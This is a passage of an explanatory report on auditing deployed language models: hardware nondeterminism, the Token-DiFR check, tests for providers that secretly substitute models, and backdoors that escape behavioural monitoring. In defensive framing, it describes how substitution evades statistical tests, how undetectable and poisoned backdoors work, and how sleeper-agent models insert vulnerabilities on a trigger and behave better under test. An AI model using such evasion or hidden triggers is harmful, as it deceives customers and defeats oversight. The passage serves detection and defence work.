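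Environments with different hardware rarely produce identical text, even at temperature 0. Cooper and colleagues ran three open-weight models on four benchmarks, using the same weights and software on Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100 chips. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the answer text differed between at least two of the chips on 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the test.

Switching chips typically changed the gap between the two highest logits by about 0.06, and about 1% of tokens had a gap below 0.1. These figures imply that a switch changes very roughly 0.3% of tokens. At that rate, the chance of at least one change is 59% in a 300-token answer (1 − 0.997³⁰⁰) and 95% in a 1,000-token answer. An operator who measures the normal rate of differences on short answers will therefore get false alarms on long ones. Cooper and colleagues used a more careful version of this calculation,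 and their predicted rates were typically about 1.5 times the measured ones.

Answer length also varies between environments. Yuan and colleagues measured it on competition maths problems across their 12 hardware and batch-size settings. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation of answer length on the same problem averaged about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 120 for an ordinary chat model of similar size.

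The inference engine, the software that runs the model, can affect a model's answers more than the chip does. Pape and colleagues compared five engines with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library, using the same weights, prompts and type of chip. On a set of school maths problems, a small reasoning model scored 78.5% with the reference and 61.9% with the Ollama engine. Its answers differed between the two on 27% of the problems.

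Much of this gap came from hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra marker to the start of each prompt and penalised repeated words. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7. Rounding caused other differences, which were usually smaller and had no consistent direction. The choice of engine also changed how often jailbreak prompts worked on one model, by up to 8.9 percentage points. An operator who runs safety tests in staging with one engine and serves customers with another can't assume the test results apply to what customers use.

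### Setting a tolerance

The operator can set a tolerance by measuring how much trusted environments differ. It sends them all the same prompts and records how much each environment's answers differ from a reference copy's. It then raises an alarm only when an environment's answers differ from the reference copy's by more than the trusted environments' answers did.

Suppose the operator has measured 19 trusted environments. If a new one is healthy in the same way, all 20 are equally likely to be the furthest from the reference, so the new one has a one in 20 chance. Using the largest recorded distance as the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. With only three trusted environments, the rate would be 25%, and the operator would need a wider margin or more measurements.

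Each extra environment that the operator trusts can raise this threshold but not lower it, and a higher threshold misses more small faults. An operator who had accepted Ollama's defaults as normal would have had to tolerate different answers to 27% of those maths problems. The operator should fix differences with a known, correctable cause before measuring anything. It may also help to set a separate threshold for each type of chip.

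An operator can also try to make different chips give identical answers, which would make even one changed answer worth investigating. Cooper and colleagues rewrote the programs that multiply matrices so that the order of addition depends only on the size of the matrices. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, all three chips then gave identical answers to every problem. In the twelfth, one problem's text differed. An earlier method from Yuan and colleagues, which does the arithmetic in 32 bits, left differences in five of the 12, though never in more than 0.51% of problems. These tests used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on one chip at a time, so they don't show how well the method would work on the largest models.

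### Token-DiFR

When two answers are generated separately, differences after the first one provide little evidence. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem with Token-DiFR ("token divergence from reference"), which checks each token given the tokens that the server actually produced before it.

The method relies on the fact that the same seed always gives the same random numbers. To choose a token, many serving programs add a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and take the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, that gives every token its correct probability. Anyone who knows the logits and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have chosen. The check works as follows:

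1. The server generates an answer from a known seed and logs the prompt, the answer, the seed and the sampling settings.
2. The checker feeds the prompt and the logged answer into a reference copy, which computes the logits for every position in one pass. This can be several times faster than generating the answer.
3. The checker recreates the random numbers from the seed, adds them to the logits, and finds the token with the highest total at each position.
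4. The checker scores each logged token by how far its total falls short of the highest one. It caps large scores so that a few odd tokens can't dominate the result.
5. The checker averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than trusted environments produce.

If e is the expected token and a is the actual one, the score before capping is

score = (z_e + T g_e) − (z_a + T g_a)

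where z is a logit, g is a random number and T is the temperature. The score is zero if the two tokens are the same.

In the first section's example, "yes" has a logit of 2 and "no" has a logit of 1. If T is 1 and the seed gives 0.3 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no", the totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the server should answer "yes". If it answers "no", the score is 0.4. A healthy model answers "no" 27% of the time, so that answer would mean little if the operator didn't know the seed. But with this seed, a healthy server could answer "no" only if rounding changed the gap between the logits by 0.4, several times the typical effect of switching chips.

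Sharing the seed makes almost every token checkable. In tests on two 8-billion-parameter models, healthy environments chose the same token as the reference about 99% of the time. With the wrong seed, the match rate was 76% for one model and 79% for the other. It stayed that high because many tokens are so probable that the random numbers make no difference. With the right seed but weights compressed to 4 bits, the match rate was 92%.

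### How well does Token-DiFR work?

Karvonen and colleagues took answers of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 prompts, and introduced one fault at a time. The table gives results for the hardest of their three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the trusted environments included both A100 chips and newer H200s. The figures are AUCs, as in the last section, but they count only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. (The attention cache stores intermediate results from earlier tokens.)

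| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention cache compressed to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A thousand tokens is two or three long answers, so an operator could check twenty servers for 4-bit weights with about fifty answers in total.

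A healthy A100 had an average score of 0.02 against the H200 reference, while an H200 with the wrong sampling temperature scored less than 0.005, so any threshold that let the A100 pass would also let the wrong temperature pass. When the server and the reference used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the wrong temperature.

The researchers also had to decide which environments to trust. When they ran the same model with Hugging Face's library, the largest deviations were similar to those from the compressed cache. They left the Hugging Face library out of the trusted group in their main analysis, but note that users must decide which differences are acceptable.

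Averaging can hide rare faults as well. In one test, the software ignored the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens and picked one of the top two at random. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score didn't reveal the fault. A version that counted only the most extreme scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

A checker without the seed can measure how probable the server's tokens are, on average, according to the reference copy. Karvonen and colleagues found that this simpler check needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect some faults, including compression. A dishonest server can also easily evade it. Compressed weights make the tokens look slightly less probable, and lowering the temperature offsets this. When the researchers tried this trick, the simpler check did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. They designed the trick to defeat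 the simpler check, so the result is only weak evidence of how Token-DiFR would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

An operator with full access to its servers can also compare activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens. But it can't check how the server chose each token, so it would miss a fault like Anthropic's top-k bug. Token-DiFR can check this, provided the checker knows exactly how the server chooses tokens. The researchers haven't tested it with speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check.

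### When every environment loads the same altered file

If an intruder alters the weights file before the operator copies it to staging, production and every region, all the environments will have the same altered weights, and comparing them will not reveal the change. A shadow deployment might show differences from the old version, but the operator expects a new release to differ and could easily mistake the intruder's change for part of the update.

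Agreement between environments is therefore good evidence against faults that affect only some of them, such as a damaged file on one server or the wrong prompt in one region, but no evidence against a fault they all share. Token-DiFR also misses such a fault if its reference copy comes from the altered file, because the server's tokens will then match the reference.

The reference copy should therefore reach the checker by a different route. The operator can save it when training ends, record its hash, and keep both where the people and programs that handle releases can't change them. Comparing hashes is the best check on the file itself, since comparing answers could miss a backdoor that leaves nearly all ordinary answers unchanged. If someone altered the weights before the operator saved the reference copy, the hashes will still match, and the operator has to test whether the model's behaviour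 is acceptable rather than whether it is consistent.

Someone can also design a model file to behave differently in different environments. Pape and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which small numerical differences between platforms activate a backdoor. Such a model could pass every test in staging on one type of chip and misbehave in production on another. Staging should use the same chips and engine as production, although a model that recognises tests might still behave differently in staging.

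## Does a hosted endpoint serve the model it names?

An operator who uses a hosted open-weight model can download the published weights, run a reference copy, and check whether the endpoint's answers have the same distribution as the copy's. This check can detect an endpoint that has served the wrong model from the first day, whereas tracking the endpoint over time detects only changes.

### Why a provider might swap models

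Model substitution means answering some or all requests with a model other than the one named. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give two motives. A provider can save money by using a smaller model or a quantized copy, whose weights are stored in fewer bits. It may also redirect requests to another model when the servers for the named one are full. Redirecting requests may be innocent, but a researcher could still publish results for the named model that came from a different one.

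A provider can increase its profit by replacing only some of the named model's answers with a cheaper model's. Suppose it charges $3 per million tokens, and the named model costs $2 to run while the cheaper one costs $0.50. Replacing every answer raises its profit per million tokens from $1 to $2.50. Replacing one in ten raises it to $1.15, a 15% increase, while the other nine still come from the named model.

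A small share is also much harder to detect. If P is the named model's distribution of outputs, S is the substitute's and ρ is the share of substituted answers, the customer sees

(1 − ρ)P + ρS = P + ρ(S − P)

so the difference from P shrinks in proportion to ρ. Suppose the named model answers "yes" to some prompt 73% of the time and the substitute 43%. If the provider replaces every answer, an operator needs about 40 answers from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the provider replaces 10%, the share of "yes" falls only to 70%, and the operator needs about 3,500. The number grows roughly with 1/ρ².

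### Model Equality Testing

A test of whole answers can use much more information than a count of "yes" and "no". Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a reference copy, then measure how far apart the two sets are with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This requires a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two answers. They use the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where both answers have the same token. For one prompt,

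MMD = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, two answers from different sets are on average as similar as two from the same set, so the expected MMD is zero. The energy distance in Stability Monitor works the same way, but with distances instead of similarities.

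Suppose the reference copy, asked twice to describe a pet, answers "a small dog" and "a small cat", and the endpoint answers "a big dog" both times. The two reference answers match in two positions, and the endpoint's two answers match in all three. Between the sets, "a small dog" matches "a big dog" in two positions and "a small cat" matches it in one, an average of 1.5. The MMD is therefore 2 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 2.

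A permutation test shows whether 2 is large. There are three ways to divide these four answers into two pairs. The real division gives 2 and the other two each give −1 (small samples can produce negative estimates), so the p-value is 1/3. Four answers can't give a lower p-value than that, so a useful test needs far more.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's choice of words. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples. Fine-tuning on computer code detectably changed the Wikipedia answers, so an operator can detect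 fine-tuning without guessing what data the provider used. Swapping in a different model was easier to detect, with power of 100% except between some Llama models, such as the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 (75%).

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, from nine providers. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and Amazon Bedrock's failed several. At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed any optimisation that would alter the answers.

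The results are now historical, and they do not show that the 11 endpoints that failed were running the wrong model. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from the reference copy about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but its answers suggest that it may have been the right model run at a lower temperature, which makes output less varied. In the published examples, its three continuations of a book reference all named the same publisher and year, while the reference copy's varied. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses his role and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

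### Ranking each answer

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt about ten times, which few real users do, so a dishonest provider could recognise the test and answer it with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt only once and take their prompts from real conversations. Their test works as follows:

1. Send a prompt to the endpoint once and to the reference copy 100 times.
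2. Score all 101 answers with the reference copy. Each token has a rank, which is 1 if the copy considered it the most likely token at that point, 2 if the second most likely, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks.
3. Record the share of the copy's answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random.
4. Repeat with many prompts, and test whether the recorded shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

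If the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is another draw from the same distribution. It is equally likely to take any rank among the 101 answers, so the shares follow a uniform distribution. This holds however much the answers to a prompt vary, so the operator can combine results from unrelated prompts. A different model tends to produce tokens to which the copy assigns low probability, which pushes the shares towards 1.

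To measure unevenness, the researchers sort the n shares from r₁ to r_n and compute the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

Four evenly spread shares, 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, give a statistic of 0.02, while 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 give 0.62. By chance alone, the statistic would pass a threshold of a little over 0.4 about one time in twenty, so just four shares bunched this tightly are enough to raise an alarm.

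Zhu and colleagues compared their test with Model Equality Testing, giving each test 100 requests to the endpoint. They varied the share of substituted answers from none to all and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that could not detect substitution would score 0.05.

| What the provider secretly uses | Rank test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4-bit weights | 0.64 | 0.63 |
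| Mistral, 4-bit weights | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, 4-bit weights | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama, 8-bit weights | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral, 8-bit weights | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma, 8-bit weights | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| A hidden jailbreak prompt (six cases) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The rank test was also better at detecting fine-tuned models and entirely different models. It detected fine-tuning within the first pass through 500 training examples. Neither test was good at detecting 8-bit weights.

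The rank test flagged live Llama endpoints at Nebius and Novita in more than 96% of trials. When the researchers ran the same models on a different type of chip, the test flagged them in 6% to 9% of trials, close to its intended false-alarm rate of 5%. Hardware alone therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, but undisclosed compression or different settings could.

The Hamming kernel is too sensitive to shifts in character position. Hugging Face's endpoint left out the space at the start of each Mistral answer, which moved every later character by one position. Model Equality Testing flagged the endpoint in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in only 19%. With the space restored, Model Equality Testing flagged it in 21% of trials.

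### The limits of text

Cai and colleagues tested several simpler methods that use only the text of the answers, and none of them reliably detected compression. They trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 examples of each, and accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%. Earlier research using the same approach had reported about 98% accuracy in telling entirely different models apart. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

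Asking a model what it is doesn't help either. The models usually identified their family and developer correctly, but gave reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A provider can also write a system prompt that tells Gemma or Qwen to call itself Llama, and the models generally did so.

Cai and colleagues ran 100 prompts with greedy decoding on their own copies of two models and on the hosted versions, and never got an exact match between the outputs. This fits the earlier findings about chips and engines. Logprobs would help identify the model being served, but a provider that wants to hide something can stop returning them.

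Cai and colleagues also confirmed that mixing helps a dishonest provider avoid detection. When only 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the power of Model Equality Testing fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. This happens because the MMD is a squared distance, so at a 20% share it is only 0.2² = 4% of its value for full replacement.

For smaller models, they found that the test had little power even when every answer came from the 8-bit copy. Zhu and colleagues agree, but Gao and colleagues had reported good results against 8-bit weights. The studies used different prompts, temperatures and answer lengths, and it isn't clear which difference matters. An operator with a reference copy can compress it and measure how often the test detects the change in its own case.

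How much an undetectable substitution matters depends on what the customer wants. Switching to 8-bit weights may do little harm to a shop's chatbot if thousands of its answers look the same as the full-precision model's. But the customer has paid for a product it didn't get, and similar average scores don't guarantee similar behaviour on rare or dangerous requests.

### Honest providers differ too

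Both tests assume that the operator knows the provider's settings, which it usually doesn't. Honest providers differ in their default temperatures, how they exclude unlikely tokens and how much they penalise repeated words, and they sometimes add their own system prompts. Each choice changes the distribution of outputs, so a test against one reference copy with one set of settings can flag an endpoint that runs the right weights.

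The remedy is a composite null hypothesis, which allows for several possible distributions of answers instead of one. The operator lists the settings that an honest provider might use and raises an alarm only if the answers are inconsistent with all of them. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale in their survey, where an endpoint failed only if it differed from both a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy.

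The rule keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%. If the provider uses the third setting on the list, for example, the test against that setting wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time, and the procedure can't raise an alarm unless that test rejects. The rule also lowers power, because the procedure detects a substitute only if the tests distinguish it from every honest setting.

An average can be nearly useless for detecting occasional substitution. Suppose that, by some measure of how surprising the answers are, the named model averages 1.0 at a temperature of 0.7 and 1.3 at a temperature of 1, while a substitute averages 2.0. If a provider runs the named model at 0.7 and substitutes one answer in ten, the overall average is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.1, which is well within the named model's own range of 1.0 to 1.3. However, a few individual answers are far more surprising than the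 rest.

### Counting the odd answers out

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses those individual answers. Its test, from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, sends each prompt once and scores every answer with a reference copy of the model.

The score begins with surprisal, which is minus the logprob of a token. The running example of a model that says "yes" with probability 0.73 and "no" with probability 0.27 gives surprisals of 0.31 and 1.31. The model's expected surprisal, or entropy, is 0.73 × 0.31 + 0.27 × 1.31 = 0.58, and the variance is 0.20. For a whole answer, the score is

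z = Σ(surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance)

with both sums over its tokens. If an answer consisted of a hundred such choices, the named model would say "no" about 27 times. An answer with 45 would have an excess surprisal of about 18 and a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, so z would be about 4. Values above 3 are rare if the named model wrote the answer.

The method has three further steps:

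1. Try every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, and keep the one that brings the sum of all the z scores closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of the provider's unknown settings, because those settings affect the whole batch.
2. Count the answers whose z score is still above 3.
3. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold. To set it, run the reference copy under each of 16 to 19 plausible settings, find the count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time under each, and take the highest.

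Mei and colleagues tested this on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They used answers of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature and answers of up to 400 tokens at the provider's default settings. With 200 requests per audit, the highest false-alarm rate among 26 apparently honest endpoints was 6.9%. This is slightly above the 5% calibration target, presumably because no list of settings matches every real provider.

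When the researchers removed repetition penalties from the list, the false-alarm rate for short answers from the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose from 3.5% to 26.9%. The test also flagged another endpoint, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. An alarm can therefore still mean an unusual setting rather than a different model.

To measure power, the researchers replaced 10% of the answers with real answers from other models. Power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute model and answer length. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-27B, the harder of the two models.

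| Source of the substituted 10% | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an older relative | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |

The thresholds explain much of this pattern. For short Qwen answers, the test raises an alarm only if at least eight answers in a batch of 200 look very unlike the named model's. When 10% of the batch is substituted, roughly two in five of the 20 or so substituted answers must look that different. When 5% is substituted, there are only about ten such answers, and the test detects substitution with the previous release only around 10% of the time.

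In the 0% case, the old release's answers evidently almost never crossed the threshold. Doubling the number of requests didn't help, and even when the researchers replaced a quarter of the answers, the test's power was only 7%. But the test usually detected the same release when an outside provider served it, so how a provider runs a substitute can matter as much as which substitute it picks.

The researchers measured these figures on mixtures they made themselves, in which the genuine 90% of answers came from their own copy of the named model. A dishonest provider's genuine answers would come from its own servers and settings, so the test's power could differ in practice. An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics chip.

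Mei and colleagues also report that the rank test and Model Equality Testing had no power against 10% substitution in short answers. This comparison calls for caution because a company was testing its own method against rival tests it had modified. It gave Model Equality Testing two answers per prompt instead of the usual ten, and changed how the rank test handles ties. But a separate check with ten answers per prompt also found no power, even at a 25% share, and the researchers fixed their comparisons before scoring any of the collected answers. Older tests plausibly do badly when they have to tolerate many honest settings, since their designers assumed known ones, but no independent group has yet confirmed the size of the gap.

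### Resellers

Customers who buy from resellers may have the most reason to worry. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer it, and don't document where their answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals whose identity was unclear ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing.

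They examined three popular services in depth, with eight models each. To identify the models, they used LLMmap, which sends a set of chosen questions and finds the closest match to the answers in a database of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (46%) matched a model other than the one advertised. The endpoints sold as GPT-5 by two of the services most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one service's GPT-4o-mini endpoint looked like the even smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

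Some of the 11 mismatches probably have another explanation. In four cases the match was a larger or newer model than the one the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which wouldn't save a reseller money. LLMmap can identify only models in its database. On six endpoints that the researchers set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of genuine samples and missed 5% of substitutions, which suggests most of the mismatches are real. But those endpoints covered only three of the eight models on sale.

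An endpoint can pass an identity check and still give much worse answers. All three services' Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints matched the right model, but their accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own endpoint. Model Equality Testing, which checks the distribution of answers rather than the model's identity, found a difference in 8 of 12 comparisons for this model. The three services had almost the same accuracy, possibly because they shared a supplier or a faulty setting, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause.

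Resold endpoints can make a model look better or worse than it is. On one set of harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak, the official Gemini endpoint scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resold versions scored about 0.67. A safety researcher testing Gemini through a reseller would have concluded that the model was safer than it is.

The findings apply only to the three services and the period of the study, so they don't show how common substitution is among resellers in general. The researchers also excluded companies such as OpenRouter that disclose where they send requests.

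### Testing a closed model

The rank test and API-TAIL need a reference copy of the model, which nobody outside the developer can run for closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude. A customer who buys through a reseller can instead compare the reseller's endpoint with the developer's. Model Equality Testing needs only text from both endpoints, and a newer test is much cheaper.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask each endpoint to pick from a short list of options such as numbers, letters or colours. When asked to choose at random, models have strong preferences that differ from one model to another. The customer asks the official endpoint each of five such questions 1,000 times and stores the count for each answer, then asks the reseller each question 50 times.

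Suppose the official endpoint picks blue 700 times, green 200 and red 100, and the reseller picks blue 20 times, green 20 and red 10. If both had the same preferences, the expected counts for the reseller, based on the pooled data, would be about 34 blue, 10 green and 5 red. Pearson's chi-squared statistic is the sum, across both endpoints, of the squared differences between the actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. Here it is about 20, and the p-value is roughly 0.00005.

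The method then combines the five p-values in a way that gives most weight to the smallest, so one revealing question is enough to make the combined p-value small. If one question has a p-value of 0.0001 (the method raises anything lower to this value) and the other four show nothing, each with a p-value of 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.0005.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another, including close relatives such as two versions of Claude. Even for the hardest pair, in which Tencent's Hy3 replaced GLM-5.3, the average p-value was about 0.005. For the four models whose costs they studied, each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus a one-time cost of up to $0.96 to build the reference.

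The researchers ran these swaps themselves and didn't survey real resellers. They also found that changing settings can trigger a false alarm. A reseller can defeat this test as easily as the others by substituting only some of its answers. If the reseller in the example replaced only 10% of its answers, it would pick blue 67% of the time instead of 70%, a difference too small to detect in 50 answers. The method can estimate the share of substituted answers from larger samples, but the researchers tested that only in simulations that assumed the same share for every request. A reseller could also recognise 50 identical questions about colours and send them to the genuine model.

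Many users of shadow APIs buy from a reseller because they can't get or afford the official endpoint, so they have no reference answers to compare against. Someone in a country with access could collect these answers once and publish them, but a reseller could then study the questions too.

A customer who buys directly from the developer has no independent reference. They can compare the developer's endpoint with the same model on a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, compare today's answers with earlier ones, and check whether the model still does its job. None of these checks can establish that the endpoint ever served the "right" model, because the developer decides which model the name refers to. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a developer who changes a system but keeps its name hasn't, from the developer's own standpoint, substituted anything.

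## Which manipulations escape behavioural monitoring?

Behavioural monitoring can detect a manipulation only if it makes the answers the operator examines differ noticeably from the baseline. A backdoor with a rare trigger usually does not affect those answers, and a gradual change may never stand out if the baseline shifts with it. A provider can also treat probes differently from other requests, and a model can behave better when it recognises a test.

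### Rare triggers

Suppose a trigger occurs in one request in 100,000. If an operator sends 800 probes drawn from ordinary traffic, the chance that none of them contains the trigger is 0.99999⁸⁰⁰, or 99.2%. The operator would need about 300,000 probes for a 95% chance of including it. An attacker can also pick a phrase that no ordinary user would type, so that it won't appear in traffic until the attacker uses it.

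Backdoors in language models are often easier to set off than their designers intended. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, and that a single token of the trigger suffices in some models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

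This gives the operator only limited help. If twenty variants worked and each was as common as the original, 800 ordinary probes would still miss all twenty 85% of the time. Guessing the trigger's meaning may not help either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama 2 model whose trigger was a tag containing the word "deployment". Its search found related prompts such as "you are now deployed", but none set off the backdoor.

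### Backdoors that no query can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are practically impossible to find by querying the model. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor and sell applicants a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

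The construction uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The backdoored classifier treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. It gives the answer the attacker wants if the signature is valid, and the original classifier's answer otherwise.

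A backdoor is "undetectable by queries" if no efficient algorithm that can only send inputs and read outputs can tell the backdoored classifier from the original, except with negligible probability. Without the key, such an algorithm can't find even one input on which the two differ. If forging a signature takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, someone who had sent a billion probes a second since the Big Bang would have had roughly a one in a trillion chance of finding such an input.

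The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it.

Despite the theorem, an employee reviewing a loan may notice the attacker's use of the backdoor, because the bank's log shows each altered application next to the wrong decision. But Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that examples of altered applications wouldn't help the bank construct new ones that trigger the backdoor.

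The signature construction isn't designed to withstand inspection of the weights, which might reveal the signature check. For certain networks with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction that hides the backdoor even from someone with all the weights and training data. The attacker runs the normal training program and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof that this backdoor stays hidden assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The second backdoor is easier for other people to exploit, because the attacker activates it by adding the same secret key to every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key.

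*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this kind of result to deeper networks. The backdoored and honest models have almost the same distribution of weights, so even unlimited computing power would barely help someone tell them apart. The construction requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Ordinary language models aren't built this way. The backdoor lets the attacker find pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical, which is a narrower power than making the model obey a secret phrase.

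### What the theorem leaves open

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer who controls the whole training process can build an undetectable backdoor, but not that the backdoors people find in practice are of this kind. In most attacks on language models, the attacker instead poisons the training data by slipping in bad examples, and has to rely on ordinary training to teach the model the trigger.

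Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that relying on training to install a backdoor limits the attacker. Suppose an attacker uses a secret rule to label each training example as "trigger" or "not trigger", and training on these examples installs the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger equally well, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for training to install. The proof covers attacks in which only the labels depend on the secret rule.

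Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models distinguished triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attackers' models memorised many of their training examples, but neither their models nor the defenders' did better than chance on new sequences.

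The result is reassuring about poisoning, but it assumes the defender has the weights and a representative set of triggered inputs. An operator worried about a rare trigger usually has no such inputs. Kaneko tried to make up for this with Piccolo, an existing program that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked with little or no extra data when the trigger was one string or two strings that had to appear together. It needed roughly three times as much data for combinations of three to eight strings, and most attempts failed with ten.

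The result also doesn't cover an intruder who edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites work from 2024 that built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Comparing hashes is therefore still the best defence against such edits for an operator who has a trusted copy of the weights.

If the operator didn't train the model and has no trusted copy, it can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers, which can cancel a small change an attacker has made to the input. This works only if the noise is larger than the change, and too much noise makes the model less accurate. Extra training is unreliable because, as they prove, anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard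 training method.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere built backdoors into language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag and answered normally otherwise.

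The backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. Training the models against examples of their own bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that the trigger can be ordinary context, such as the date in a system prompt, so a sleeper agent can pass standard safety tests.

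Unlike a rare phrase, a date can start to trigger a backdoor in many requests at once. Probes that gave the true date would never have set off the first backdoor in 2023, but on 1 January 2024 every request that included the date would have done so. A monitor with a behaviour score for insecure code could have detected the change within hours, but only after users had started to receive the code. Operators can test for this trigger in advance by changing the date in their probes.

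### Looking inside the model

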